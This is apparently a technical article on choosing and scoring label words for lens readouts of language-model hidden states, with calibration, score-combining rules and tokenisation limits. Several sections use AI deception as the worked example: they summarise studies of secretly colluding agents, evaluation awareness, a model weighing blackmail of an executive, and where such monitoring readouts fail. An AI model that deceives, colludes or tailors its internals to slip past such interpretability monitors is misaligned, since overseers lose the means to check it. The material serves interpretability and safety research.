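Label words found by search scored at most a few points higher than hand-picked ones, and in the worst case 26 points lower. They fell furthest behind when examples were scarce. They did well when a good word is hard to think of, as for the concept of two sentences meaning the same thing, where Gao and colleagues' search scored 77.2 and hand-picked words scored 74.5. The only method that clearly outperformed hand-picked words with just four examples per class also uses the class name. So for a concept with an obvious name, words chosen by hand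 starting from that name are hard to improve on.

When a program chooses the label words, several per class are safer than one. In Wang and colleagues' tests on film reviews without fine-tuning, accuracy was 68.8% with the single best word AMuLaP chose for each class, 87.0% with its longer lists, and 83.6% with the hand-picked words "great" and "terrible".

### When the target is a hidden state

A classifier can use any label word that picks out the right sentences, even "Hi". When we use a label word to read a hidden state, we also claim that the model represents the concept the word names. "Hi" cannot support that claim, however well it separates the data.

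There is also a mathematical reason for caution. A single word's score is a linear probe, up to the norm step, and so is a sum of word scores with weights a:

score(h) = Σ a_w (u_w · J h) = (Jᵀ Σ a_w u_w) · h,

where u_w is the row of the unembedding matrix for word w and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The bracket holds the probe's weights. In the toy model, giving "film" a weight of −1 produces the direction (0, −1), which no single word has. With tens of thousands of words and a free choice of weights, a program can copy almost any probe. Choosing the words by how well they separate labelled texts is a coarser way of fitting the same probe. Kho and colleagues went all the way and replaced the label words with a small trained network over the scores of the whole vocabulary. With few examples it averaged 65.7, level with the hand-picked words.

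A supervised probe is a good tool, but a researcher has to test it on data that wasn't used to build it. This is easy to forget after a word search, because the result looks like an ordinary word list. Suppose a researcher has five texts with deception, five without, and 10,000 candidate words whose scores have nothing to do with deception. Each word has a 1 in 252 chance of scoring higher on all five deceptive texts than on any of the others, so about 40 words will do so by luck.

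Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, give an example for a concept close to deception. They used NARCBench, a benchmark in which four AI agents work together on a task and, in some runs, two have secret instructions to collude against it. The researchers read the J-lens's top ten words at each of twenty middle layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, just before each reply. They sorted words into three groups: misrepresentation, concealment and remorse. At least one listed word appeared for 86 of 100 colluders, and for 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions.

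However, Molinari and Bettineschi chose the groups from words that were over-represented in the colluders' own readouts at that same position. Some of the gap between 86 and 33 therefore comes from how they chose the words, and only a test on new transcripts could show how much. The problem is clearer in another of their tasks, where one agent secretly signals the card count in a gambling game. Their words for a "hot" count include "nonsense", "atypical" and "misguided". For a neutral count, they kept a word only if it appeared at least 1.8 times as often on neutral hands as on either other kind. These words may carry real information about the count without naming it.

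Still, a search can turn up words that few people would put on a list for deception. Remorse words such as "regret" and "apologies" appeared for 51 colluders and only 3 honest agents. These words may reflect guilt-like content in the model's representation of the task, or the model may have been about to apologise or refuse. The second explanation is possible because *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that J-lens readouts mix predictions of the next few tokens with concepts.

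Molinari and Bettineschi also tested a fixed list of 18 words, including "fake", "trick", "covert", "deceive" and "dishonest", which they scored against 32 neutral words such as "apple" and "chair". They compared it with supervised probes, always testing the probes on a subject area left out of training. The figures are AUCs for telling runs with collusion from runs without:

| Model | Fixed list | Supervised probe |
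|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.395 | 0.988 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.746 | 0.984 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The same words were nearly perfect on one model and no better than guessing on another, so a list that works on one model needs to be tested again on the next. The probe's advantage shrank on different kinds of scenarios, such as a developer working with three reviewers. On these, the probe averaged 0.729 and the list 0.652, and the list was slightly ahead on Llama. The older classification results cannot show this trade-off, because they come from models with at most a few hundred million parameters and mostly from tests on the same kind of text used for training.

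The fixed list is also partly specific to the benchmark, since "signal", "decode" and "partner" describe how NARCBench's colluders operate, not deception in general. To use the data without biasing the results, a researcher can split the scenarios in two, choose words on one half, fix the list, and report results only for the other.

### Two senses, synonyms and near neighbours

A label word with two senses gets a single score for both. "Hidden" is an obvious candidate for deception, but it is also a common programming term, as in the hidden elements of a web page. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) broke a model's computation into thousands of features and labelled those that seemed related to deception. Its list has one feature for "concealment and deception" and another for code, especially "hidden" elements. The model apparently represents the two senses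 separately, but the score for a label word may combine them. "Lie", "trick" and "scheme" are also ambiguous, and "bias" may refer to statistics.

The easiest way to guard against a word's unwanted senses is to require several words in the list to score high together. "Lie" can rise because someone is lying down, and "trick" because of a magic show, but few subjects other than deception raise both. It also helps to test the list on texts that use the words in their unwanted senses. If "hidden" scores high on ordinary web code, it doesn't belong in a list for auditing a coding agent.

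Synonyms cause the opposite error. A model may represent deception in a way that raises the score of "mislead" but not "deceive", and a verbalizer that uses only "deceive" then misses it. In one transcript from Molinari and Bettineschi's experiment, the Chinese word 误导 ("mislead") appeared in a colluding agent's readout while the agent wrote English, so the word list for a model trained on a lot of Chinese should include Chinese words. Adding more forms of the same word helps less. Molinari and Bettineschi point out that the lens directions of different tokens can overlap. The more two directions overlap, the less information the second word adds.

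This suggests adapting NPPrompt to hidden states by comparing words' lens directions instead of their input embeddings. Gong and colleagues include the norm step's fixed rescaling in these directions. The comparison shows which words the lens can distinguish at a given layer. Two words with nearly the same direction count as one piece of evidence.

The hardest case is a token that is close to the concept but names something else. Molinari and Bettineschi's misrepresentation group contains "wrong", "incorrect" and "misunderstanding", which name mistakes rather than deception. Honest agents in their scenarios discuss errors in audits and statistics, which may well explain some of the 33 honest agents who triggered a listed word. The group also includes the fragment "misunder", which the single-token test would have removed. When the only available tokens are close to the concept but don't name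 it, the researcher should name the reading after the word, for example "error" rather than "deception".

### What each method would give for deception

The lists below illustrate what each method tends to return and are not the output of any model. For the methods that need labelled data, suppose the texts are sales chats and most of the dishonest ones happen to be about used cars.

| Method | Illustrative words | Main problem |
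|---|---|---|
| Own name | deception | Only one word, and some tokenisers may split it |
| Written by hand | lie, deceive, trick, fake, mislead, pretend | Several have a second sense |
| Likelihood ratio | mileage, engine, mislead | Picks up the subject of the texts |
| AMuLaP | perfect, new, reliable | Common words that a dishonest seller would use |
| Label-aware ("deceptive and ___") | dishonest, manipulative, cruel | Cruelty often goes with deception but is something else |
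| Neighbours of the name | Deception, deceptive, deceive, deceit | Mostly one word in different forms |
| Knowledge base | fraud, bluff, hoax, camouflage, illusion | Much of it only loosely related |

A sensible starting list would be "deceive", "deceptive", "mislead", "dishonest", "pretend" and "fraud", in whichever forms are single tokens, plus 欺骗 ("deceive") for a model that handles Chinese. But leaving out every ambiguous word would exclude some useful ones, such as "trick" in Anthropic's malicious-code model. Keeping ambiguous words in a second list, and checking the text whenever one scores high, avoids most of this loss.

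For some lies, words for the concealed fact, such as "refund", are a better target than the word "deception". *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checked that an agent knew what the other party was entitled to, then used the J-lens to look for signs of that entitlement while the agent gave a deceptive answer. Such readings can show that the truth was still available to the model when it wrote something else, which a high score for "deception" cannot. The paper warns, however, that they are not direct measures of belief or intention.

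## Turning word scores into a score for the concept

A verbalizer that lists several words for a concept produces several scores, but comparing two concepts takes one number for each. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hidden state leans towards "fake" or "real". Each word has three single-token forms, and a lens gives them these invented probabilities:

| Word | With leading space | Bare | Capitalised |
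|---|---|---|---|
| fake | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| real | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The answer depends on how the researcher combines the numbers in each row.

### Five ways to combine scores

Write L for the list of n tokens that stand for a concept, and p(w) for the probability of token w.

| Rule | Formula | fake | real | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One form only | p(w) for the form with a leading space | 0.030 | 0.040 | real |
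| Highest score | max of p(w) over L | 0.030 | 0.040 | real |
| Sum of probabilities | Σ p(w) over L | 0.060 | 0.046 | fake |
| Mean log-probability | (1/n) Σ log p(w) over L | −4.01 | −5.14 | fake |
| Rank in the top k | number of tokens in L among the k most probable | 3 | 1 | fake |

The last row is for k = 10, with an assumed probability of 0.008 for the tenth most probable token. If that probability were 0.025 instead, each word would have one form in the top ten, and the rule could not separate the words.

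The easiest rule to reproduce is to use only one form of the word. It works when only one form is likely to come next, as after "Answer:". In the middle layers it is less clear which form to use, and here the rule leaves out half of the probability on "fake".

Taking the highest word score works well for a list of synonyms. A model that represents dishonesty may give a high score to "fake" or "fraud", and the concept should count as present if either word scores high. But a single word with a second meaning can decide the result, and each added word makes a high score more likely.

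The argument for adding probabilities is that a model produces one token at a time, so "fake" and "Fake" cannot both come next, and the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. Rare forms barely change this sum, but one common word can dominate it. If "wrong" has a probability of 0.2 and "fake" has 0.03, the sum mostly reflects "wrong".

The mean log-probability is high only if all the words score fairly high. A word's log-probability is its raw score minus log Z, where Z is the total that the softmax divides by. Z is the same for every word, so comparing two concepts at one hidden state gives the same result whether we average log-probabilities or raw scores. Schick and colleagues average raw scores in their multi-verbalizer and use the mean in place of the single word's score in PET's formula.

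A single improbable form can lower this mean a lot. Suppose the researcher adds "FAKE", with probability 0.00001, to the list for "fake". The sum rises only from 0.060 to 0.06001, but the mean log-probability falls from −4.01 to −5.88, and the mean rule now favours "real". Anyone who uses the mean should therefore include the same forms for both concepts.

The sum has the opposite weakness, because a longer list collects more probability. *OpenPrompt* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the software library, gives an example verbalizer that maps "negative" to "bad" alone and "positive" to "good", "wonderful" and "great". Summing would add three probabilities for "positive" but count only one for "negative".

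Schick and colleagues found that accuracy stayed fairly stable as they varied the number of words per label from 1 to 100, and was highest at 3. They used fine-tuned models, so the stability may not hold for a lens.

The choice between probabilities and raw scores matters most when a researcher compares different hidden states. In the toy model from the first section, the hidden state (2, 1) gives "good" a probability of 0.72. If the hidden state changes to (2, 5), the raw score for "good" stays at 2, but the score for "film" rises from 1 to 5. The probability of "good" drops to 0.05 and its rank falls from first to second, although the part of the hidden state that concerns "good" has not changed. The probability ratio between "good" and "bad" is the same in both cases. It is therefore safer to compare two concepts at one hidden state than to compare one concept's probability across two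 hidden states.

Donnelly and colleagues used both kinds of score in their search for evaluation awareness. They added up the J-lens probabilities of all the words in a list, which they call a bucket, and took the logarithm. One version used this number alone, another subtracted the same number for a bucket of control words, and a third subtracted the number for deployment words from the number for evaluation words. They averaged each readout over layers 24 to 58, a range they took from earlier work to avoid tuning it to their own labels. The buckets and versions gave 22 readouts in all. The large gap between the two readouts reported in the first section shows how much the choice among them can matter.

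### When several forms share the probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how scoring only one form of an answer can go wrong in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. Because probabilities add up to 1, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can score higher. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. They also report that GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" to "U.S. of A."

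In principle the sum solves the problem, if the list contains every expression with the same meaning. In practice nobody can write that list, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and many are partial synonyms. But they also showed that it is possible to tell when the missing synonyms cannot matter. Competition cannot change the answer if

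1 − Σ p(option) < p(best option) − p(second-best option).

The left side is all the probability that falls outside the options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45, still less than the 0.55 for "whirlpool bath".

The same test shows that a lens reading can depend on which word forms are counted. With only the leading-space forms, "real" leads "fake" by 0.040 to 0.030, and the remaining 0.93 of the probability is on other tokens. The gap of 0.010 is far too small to rule out a reversal, and adding two more forms of each word does reverse the order. Most lens readings probably have the same weakness, since a few label words rarely hold much of the total probability.

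### Dividing by a baseline

Hu and colleagues corrected for common words by dividing each word's probability by its average over unlabelled texts. Holtzman and colleagues use a baseline that needs no extra texts. They define the score of an answer y to a question x as

score(y) = p(y | x) / p(y | x₀),

where x₀ is a short stub of the prompt without the question's content. They call the logarithm of this ratio domain conditional pointwise mutual information. For example, GPT-3 had to complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". It gave "it was crowded" the higher probability, although bars usually close at a fixed hour. The stub was the single word "because". After dividing by the probability of each answer after "because", "it was 3 AM" won.

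Across GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, this score was the best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets, depending on the model. On film reviews, the test most relevant to label words because each answer is one token, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 63.6% to 71.4%. It did worse than plain probability on some tests, including a set of easy science questions, where the same model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that those questions favour stock phrases that are likely in any context.

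It is less clear that the gain comes from removing competition. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a dataset of causes and effects, so that the model scored the same sentence after each option instead of scoring the options themselves, which makes competition impossible. In the four GPT-3 models, plain probability scored 68.4%, 75.8%, 79.2% and 85.2% on the original dataset, and 68.4%, 76.8%, 79.0% and 83.6% on the reversed one. Removing the competition barely helped, whereas dividing by the baseline gave 74.4%, 77.0%, 84.2% and 89.2%. Holtzman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability does worse. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may hide some of the benefit of removing competition. Still, the division seems to do more than undo competition, and the obvious candidate is that it corrects for how common each answer is.

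Wiegreffe and colleagues also object that dividing by the baseline penalises answers that are right for many questions, because those answers have high baselines. In their experiments, dividing always improved accuracy when the prompt did not show the answer options. For the two strongest models they tested, though, prompts without the options often gave the worst results, and dividing generally lowered accuracy when the options were shown. A lens reading resembles the case without options, because the model isn't told which words the researcher will score. The results for that case therefore seem the better guide, and they favour dividing.

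Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed a similar correction, contextual calibration, in *Calibrate Before Use*. (This is not the Zhao behind NPPrompt.) They found that when GPT-3 sorted Wikipedia texts into 14 equally common types, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". GPT-3 tended to choose a type more often if its name was more common on the web (correlation 0.67).

Their method keeps the whole prompt, including any worked examples, and replaces only the text to be classified with something empty of content, such as "N/A". It then divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input:

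q(l) = [p(l) / p₀(l)] / Σ [p(l′) / p₀(l′)].

In one prompt for film reviews, GPT-3 scored "N/A" as 61.8% positive. A review scored as 58% positive would normally count as positive. Calibration divides each label's score by its score for "N/A", giving 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the review counts as negative. Calibration therefore moves the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

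The gains were largest without worked examples in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 went from 22.0% to 59.7% on the Wikipedia types and from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics, but it did not improve on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With eight examples, the gain on the Wikipedia types shrank to 4.6 points.

The choice of neutral input also matters. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues tried several on film reviews with one worked example, where accuracy without calibration was 66.5%:

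| Neutral input | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on news topics |
|---|---|---|
| None (no calibration) | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| A string of random letters | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| Average of "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |

Every neutral input helped, but their results differed by up to ten points, and the best one for reviews was not the best for news. Averaging over several seems the safest choice. Later methods use inputs closer to the real task. One of them, described in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), builds its neutral input from random words in the task's own texts. The unlabelled texts that Hu and colleagues used are even closer to the real task.

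For the "fake" and "real" example, suppose we apply the lens at the same layer and position on a set of neutral prompts, and the probabilities of the three forms add up to 0.012 for "fake" and 0.046 for "real". The calibrated ratios are then 0.060/0.012 = 5.0 for "fake" and 0.046/0.046 = 1.0 for "real". The probability of "fake" is five times its usual level, while that of "real" is at its usual level. "Real" led under the first two rules only because it is a common word.

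Very small baselines are the main danger of this method. A rare token that goes from 0.000001 to 0.00002 has a ratio of 20, higher than the 5.0 for "fake", but both probabilities are so small that they could be noise. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that language models estimate the probabilities of very unlikely tokens poorly. Adding up the forms before dividing helps, and so does ignoring any word whose probability is tiny in both readings. The neutral prompts also must not evoke the concept. If they are themselves artificial test questions, they may already raise the probability of "fake", and the division will remove part of what the researcher is looking for.

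### What recent studies do

As of 2026, researchers who read hidden states have not settled on one rule for combining word scores. In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) used the logit lens to predict whether a statement is true. For each of six words ("True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect"), they averaged the raw scores of six forms: title case, upper case and lower case, each with and without a leading space. They did not merge "True" with "Yes" or "Correct", because they wanted to follow each word separately from layer to layer.

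A small neural network took the six averages at each layer as input. It was trained on statements from five subject areas and tested on a sixth. On Llama 3.1 8B it classified 90.7% of the statements correctly, compared with 90.5% for the same kind of network trained on the full hidden state at the best layer. So 192 numbers (six words at 32 layers) carried about as much usable information as the 4,096 numbers of one hidden state. But the model's own answers were already right 90.0% of the time, so neither method added much. The gain was larger on the weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, where accuracy rose from 50.8% to 73.9%.

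The network can learn to correct for a bad average, so these results are weak evidence about whether the mean is the best rule. Lee and Yoshinaga also found that the scores for affirmative words rose earlier than those for negative words, whether or not the final answer was "True". A researcher who reads the scores directly and sees "True" ahead of "False" at a middle layer could easily mistake this general tendency for a judgement about the statement.

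De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, studied models that answer questions about images. They instead took the highest raw score among a few synonyms for each concept, such as "grey" for "gray", since the model might answer with any of them. They applied this rule to every method they compared, so it did not favour their own, which approximated everything between the image and the answer by a single matrix, much as the J-lens does for later layers.

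Their approximation also has a constant part, the average of the model's final hidden states over the sample images. This constant makes some words more probable than others whatever object is in the image. It made "gray" about 49 times as probable as "silver", because "gray" is the more common word, and "blue" about 33 times as probable as "red", because of which colours were in the sample. De Senneville and colleagues therefore set the constant to zero when choosing among a fixed set of answers.

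Removing the constant part caused a new problem when the method could choose from the whole vocabulary. When the question was about colour, it would return "taxi" for a yellow taxi, because the constant part had kept words that did not answer the question from ranking highly. The solution was to use the constant part only as a filter, keeping the 200 words it ranks highest and scoring them without it. For colours, materials, shapes and activities that were not in the sample, this matched the model's own answer 30.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% with the constant part left in and 14.7% with it removed entirely. A verbalizer already limits the candidates to the label words, so researchers who use one can subtract the baseline without this side effect.

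Based on these studies, a reasonable default is to add the probabilities of each word's forms, divide by the same sum on neutral texts, and report each word separately. If you need a single number, the mean of the logarithms of these ratios weights all words equally, while the highest ratio is better at catching a concept that shows up through only one word.

### How ranks mislead

Counting words in the top k is popular because the result is easy to read. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses this rule to measure whether Qwen3-8B represents a claim as false. For each token the model writes and each layer the study covers, the paper counts how many of the J-lens's top ten tokens are on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words for falsity. The list includes "false" and "bogus", but also "confusion" and "misunderstanding".

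A longer list is more likely to have a word in the top ten by chance. If the top ten were a random draw from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, a list of 5 words would have a 0.1% chance of at least one hit, and a list of 50 words a 1% chance. Over twenty layers with independent draws, the chances would be 2% and 18%. Neighbouring layers are similar, which lowers these figures, but label words tend to be more common than the average token, which raises them. Counts for a list of 50 falsity words and a list of 10 truth words are therefore not directly comparable. Each list needs a control list of the same length, with words that are about equally common.

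Common tokens are a bigger problem, because they rank high in nearly every reading. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, traced part of the cause in GPT-2 to the norm step, which adds a fixed vector b to every hidden state just before the unembedding matrix. This adds u_w · b to the score of each token w, whatever the text. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between this added score and word frequency was 0.78.

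Kobayashi and colleagues then removed b and measured how far the model's average predictions lay from the word frequencies in its training text, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The distance rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the largest GPT-2, so the largest model must keep most of its information about word frequency elsewhere. Many newer models have no such vector. Gong and colleagues write the norm step of the models they study as a rescaling with nothing added. Subtracting b is therefore a partial remedy at best, whereas measuring the baseline on neutral texts works for any model.

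### The failed replication on GPT-2

The failed attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2, mentioned earlier, shows how much word frequency can distort a rank. The replicator, a beginner in the field, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The code passed two checks. The two lenses gave identical output when J was set to the identity matrix, and the computed Jacobian agreed with the directly measured effects of small nudges.

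The main measure was the rank that each lens gave to the model's own next token, over 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. The second measure was the probability that each lens gave to the tokens one to five places ahead. This should suit the J-lens better because it averages effects on later positions, but it still gave those tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did.

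The replicator had fitted J on only 30 text sequences, compared with the thousand that Gurnee and colleagues used. A second fit on 150 sequences changed almost nothing. Since ten sequences were enough on Sonnet 4.5, the small sample may not explain the result, though 150 is far fewer than a thousand and GPT-2 is a very different model. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the replicator reports that the J-lens did better at one layer out of 23, with a rank of 221 against 220, effectively a tie.

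The replicator used a sample of 300,000 tokens to measure the fixed extra score that both lenses share, to see how much word frequency affected the ranks. This score had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. After it was subtracted, the logit lens's median rank at the earliest layer worsened from 43 to 910, so most of its apparently good early rank came from a preference for common words. The J-lens's median rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, which is worse than the roughly 25,000 expected from a random ordering of the vocabulary. The logit lens remained ahead at every layer.

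In one experiment, the J-lens improved by giving nearly the same list of tokens for every prompt, which scored well because the next token in ordinary text is often a common one. The replicator kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in J and set the rest to zero, and the J-lens now won at 7 of the 11 layers. Its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine distinct tokens ever came first over the 60 prompts. The remaining numbers belonged to two positions in the hidden state that are known to take extreme values in GPT-2 whatever the text. Counting the distinct top tokens across different texts takes one line of code and would expose this fault in any lens.

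The replication is weaker evidence about the J-lens as a way to read concepts. The J-lens was already known to be weak at predicting the next token, so its loss on the main measure is expected, although the size of the gap is surprising. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The replicator did not run the test with known intermediate concepts, on which the J-lens had won.

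## What goes unread when every label must be one token

A lens has one direction per token, which for the J-lens is the token's row in the product of W_U and J. The lens can therefore read out only concepts whose names are single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues list this first among the limitations of their method.

A weighted sum of word scores can copy almost any probe, as an earlier section showed, so requiring one-token labels limits which concepts can be named rather than which directions can be read. A reader can't tell from a table of weights over thousands of words which concept it stands for.

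Two counts give a rough idea of how many concepts lack a single-token label. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* collected 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B. Gong and colleagues drew 87,157 concepts that take two to six tokens from Open English WordNet, a lexical database, after removing verb phrases, Latin species names and other entries that don't work as labels. Newer models have more single-token words than Llama 2, and many WordNet entries are obscure, so the true gap for useful concepts is probably smaller than tenfold. Most tokenisers do not merge across a space, so a larger vocabulary may add "blackmail" but not "black hole". In the 2,400 test prompts that Gong and colleagues wrote, 63% of the concepts were phrases of two or more words.

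### What the lens shows instead

The top entries of the J-lens included "black" and "ext" on a transcript in which a model considers blackmailing an executive. "Ext" is presumably the start of "extortion". For a prompt whose unstated step is photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot". "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection".

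These cases lose different amounts of information. "Prompt" and "injection" are both words, and a reader who sees both near the top can combine them, although nothing in the ranking links them. "Phot" could also begin "photography" or "photon", and "ext" could begin "extra", "extend" or "external". How much a fragment reveals depends on where the tokeniser splits the word. Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into "Hawai" and "i", but lower-case "hawaii" into "ha", "w", "ai" and "i". The name is easy to recognise from "Hawai" but hard to recognise from any of the lower-case pieces.

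The first piece of a multi-token word tends to appear because the J-lens measures a model's tendency to produce a token, and the model cannot write "photosynthesis" without writing "phot" first. The later pieces usually become likely only after the earlier ones are in the text.

A fragment can still be useful to someone who has the text it came from. Gong and colleagues gave five models a sentence that described a concept without naming it, plus the correct first token of the name, and the models completed the name exactly in 89.9% of cases. But the sentences were written to identify the concept, so they supplied much of the information, and a real transcript may describe a plan far less clearly. The fragment also has to reach the top of the ranking, and it often does not, according to the figures on prompt wording below.

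### How much is lost as names get longer

Gurnee and colleagues measured what is lost using multi-hop prompts, whose answers depend on an unstated intermediate step. In the earlier example, the intermediate step is "Mars" and the answer is "red". They chose prompts whose intermediate concepts had names one to four tokens long, and ran two tests.

The first test used 126 prompts and counted how often the concept appeared in a lens's top ten. The J-lens read single-token concepts well, but its success fell sharply as concept names grew longer. Averaging the J-lens scores of a name's pieces did not help.

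The second test checked whether the model uses the direction that the lens assigns to a concept. It swaps one concept for another inside the hidden state and looks at whether the answer changes to match. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. To make a swap, put the two words' lens directions in the columns of a matrix V and compute

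c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so that c says how much of each direction the hidden state contains, and σ exchanges the two numbers in c. In the toy model with the logit lens, "good" has direction (1, 0) and "film" has (0, 1). The hidden state (2, 1) contains 2 of the first and 1 of the second, so the swap gives (1, 2), and "film" now scores highest. In a real model, everything outside the two directions stays as it was.

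This test used 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single-token names and 59 with longer ones. The J-lens again did much worse on the longer names. For example, the model answers "Russian" when asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the J-lens directions of the fragments "tch" and "beeth" does not change the answer to "German", but swapping directions built for the whole names does. Those directions came from the template lens, described in the next section, whose success stayed roughly level for names of one to four tokens in both tests.

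The template lens and the J-lens performed similarly on single-token names. The template lens was slightly worse at reading and modestly better at swaps, but this reversed on another set of 50 prompts, all with single-token concepts. The test of different name lengths had only 126 prompts across four lengths, or about 30 per length on average, so a 95% interval around a 50% success rate would run from about 34% to 66%. The results are good evidence that the J-lens handles long names badly, but they only weakly indicate how much worse it does with four tokens than with three.

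Gong and colleagues' experiments help explain why averaging the pieces fails. An average ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same direction. In the test that split 500 single-token words in two, the average of both pieces identified the right word for 23% to 67% of the words. It beat the first piece alone on four of the five models, but only by 3 to 10 percentage points. They also collected 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token and tested whether each concept ranked above its partner on its own prompt. The first piece cannot separate any of these pairs. The average was right on both prompts for 18 pairs on Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 7 on each of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. Chance would give about 9.

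### The missing word is often in the model

Several studies indicate that models build a representation of the whole word, in addition to handling "phot" and the pieces after it. If so, the lens misses that representation when it shows only the pieces.

Kaplan and colleagues first checked whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes real words from nonsense made of the same pieces. They took 10,000 words that are split into several pieces and shuffled the pieces into nonwords, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier that looked up the four most similar hidden states told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13 when it used the hidden state at the last piece. At the second-to-last piece, accuracy was only 61%, so the model seems to recognise the word when the last piece arrives.

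Kaplan and colleagues also tested at which layer the whole word can be recovered. When the model had to repeat a split word from the hidden state of its last piece, success rose quickly to 64% at layers 5 to 7 of 32, then declined, perhaps because later layers are more involved in predicting what comes next. For most words three to five layers were enough, though some took as many as 15. The researchers suggest that the model may have no unified representation of the 23% of words it could not repeat from any layer. But it may represent some of these as whole words and still fail the test, which requires a vector from inside the model to work as an input.

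Feucht and colleagues found another sign of the same process in the loss of token information. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to recover the token at a given position and the tokens around it. At most positions, the classifiers could still do this after several layers. At the last token of a split word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped steeply in the early layers, as if the model had discarded the pieces. Accuracy did not drop this way at the first token, "Star".

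Erasure shows that the model overwrites the pieces, but it does not show what the model writes in their place. Feucht and colleagues used it to search 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that Llama 2 treats as single units. They recovered about 1,800, of which 45% were split words or names, but missed most of the split words and names in the articles. On Llama 3, only 5% of the recovered sequences were split words or names. They attribute this to Llama 3's larger vocabulary, which already covers more words, so its hidden units tend to be longer phrases such as "gold medalists".

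A model can also fail to combine a word's tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* split single-token words into pieces and compared the resulting hidden states, near the end of the network, with those for the intact words. Llama 2 handled "ad" plus "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced", but after "advance" plus "d" it predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word. For the fifth of splits whose hidden states were closest to the intact word's, the model predicted the same next token as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the furthest fifth. A probe on an early layer could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.94. The study covers only words that also exist as single tokens, since the others have no intact version to compare with, and rare technical terms may fare worse. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026)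 adds that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word step by step before they represent the whole word, so a word can also be only partly assembled.

These results all concern words in the input, but an auditor usually cares about concepts that the model inferred and that don't appear in the text. The best evidence here about such concepts is the Tchaikovsky swap. The swap used a direction for the whole name and changed the model's answer, so the model was using something close to that direction, even though the J-lens's only label for the name was "tch".

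### Why a label word can be absent

The one-token rule is only one possible reason a word fails to appear. It helps to go through the reasons from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The name is not a single token | Encode it | Two or more tokens come back |
| The model favours another word | Read the full ranking, not just the listed words | A synonym or a translation ranks high |
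| The lens fails at that layer | Score a control word whose concept is certainly active | The control word is missing too |
| The model uses the concept without naming it | Ask the model to name it | The word appears once the question is there |
| The model does not represent the concept | Train a probe, and test tasks that need the concept | The probe stays at chance and the model fails the tasks |

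**The name is not a single token.** A word can be a single token in one form but not in another. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026), which applies a version of the J-lens to models that take images as well as text, notes that Qwen3-VL has a single token for " bicycle" with a leading space but splits the bare word into "b" and "icycle". If no form of the word is a single token, its absence from the readout is not evidence about whether the concept is present.

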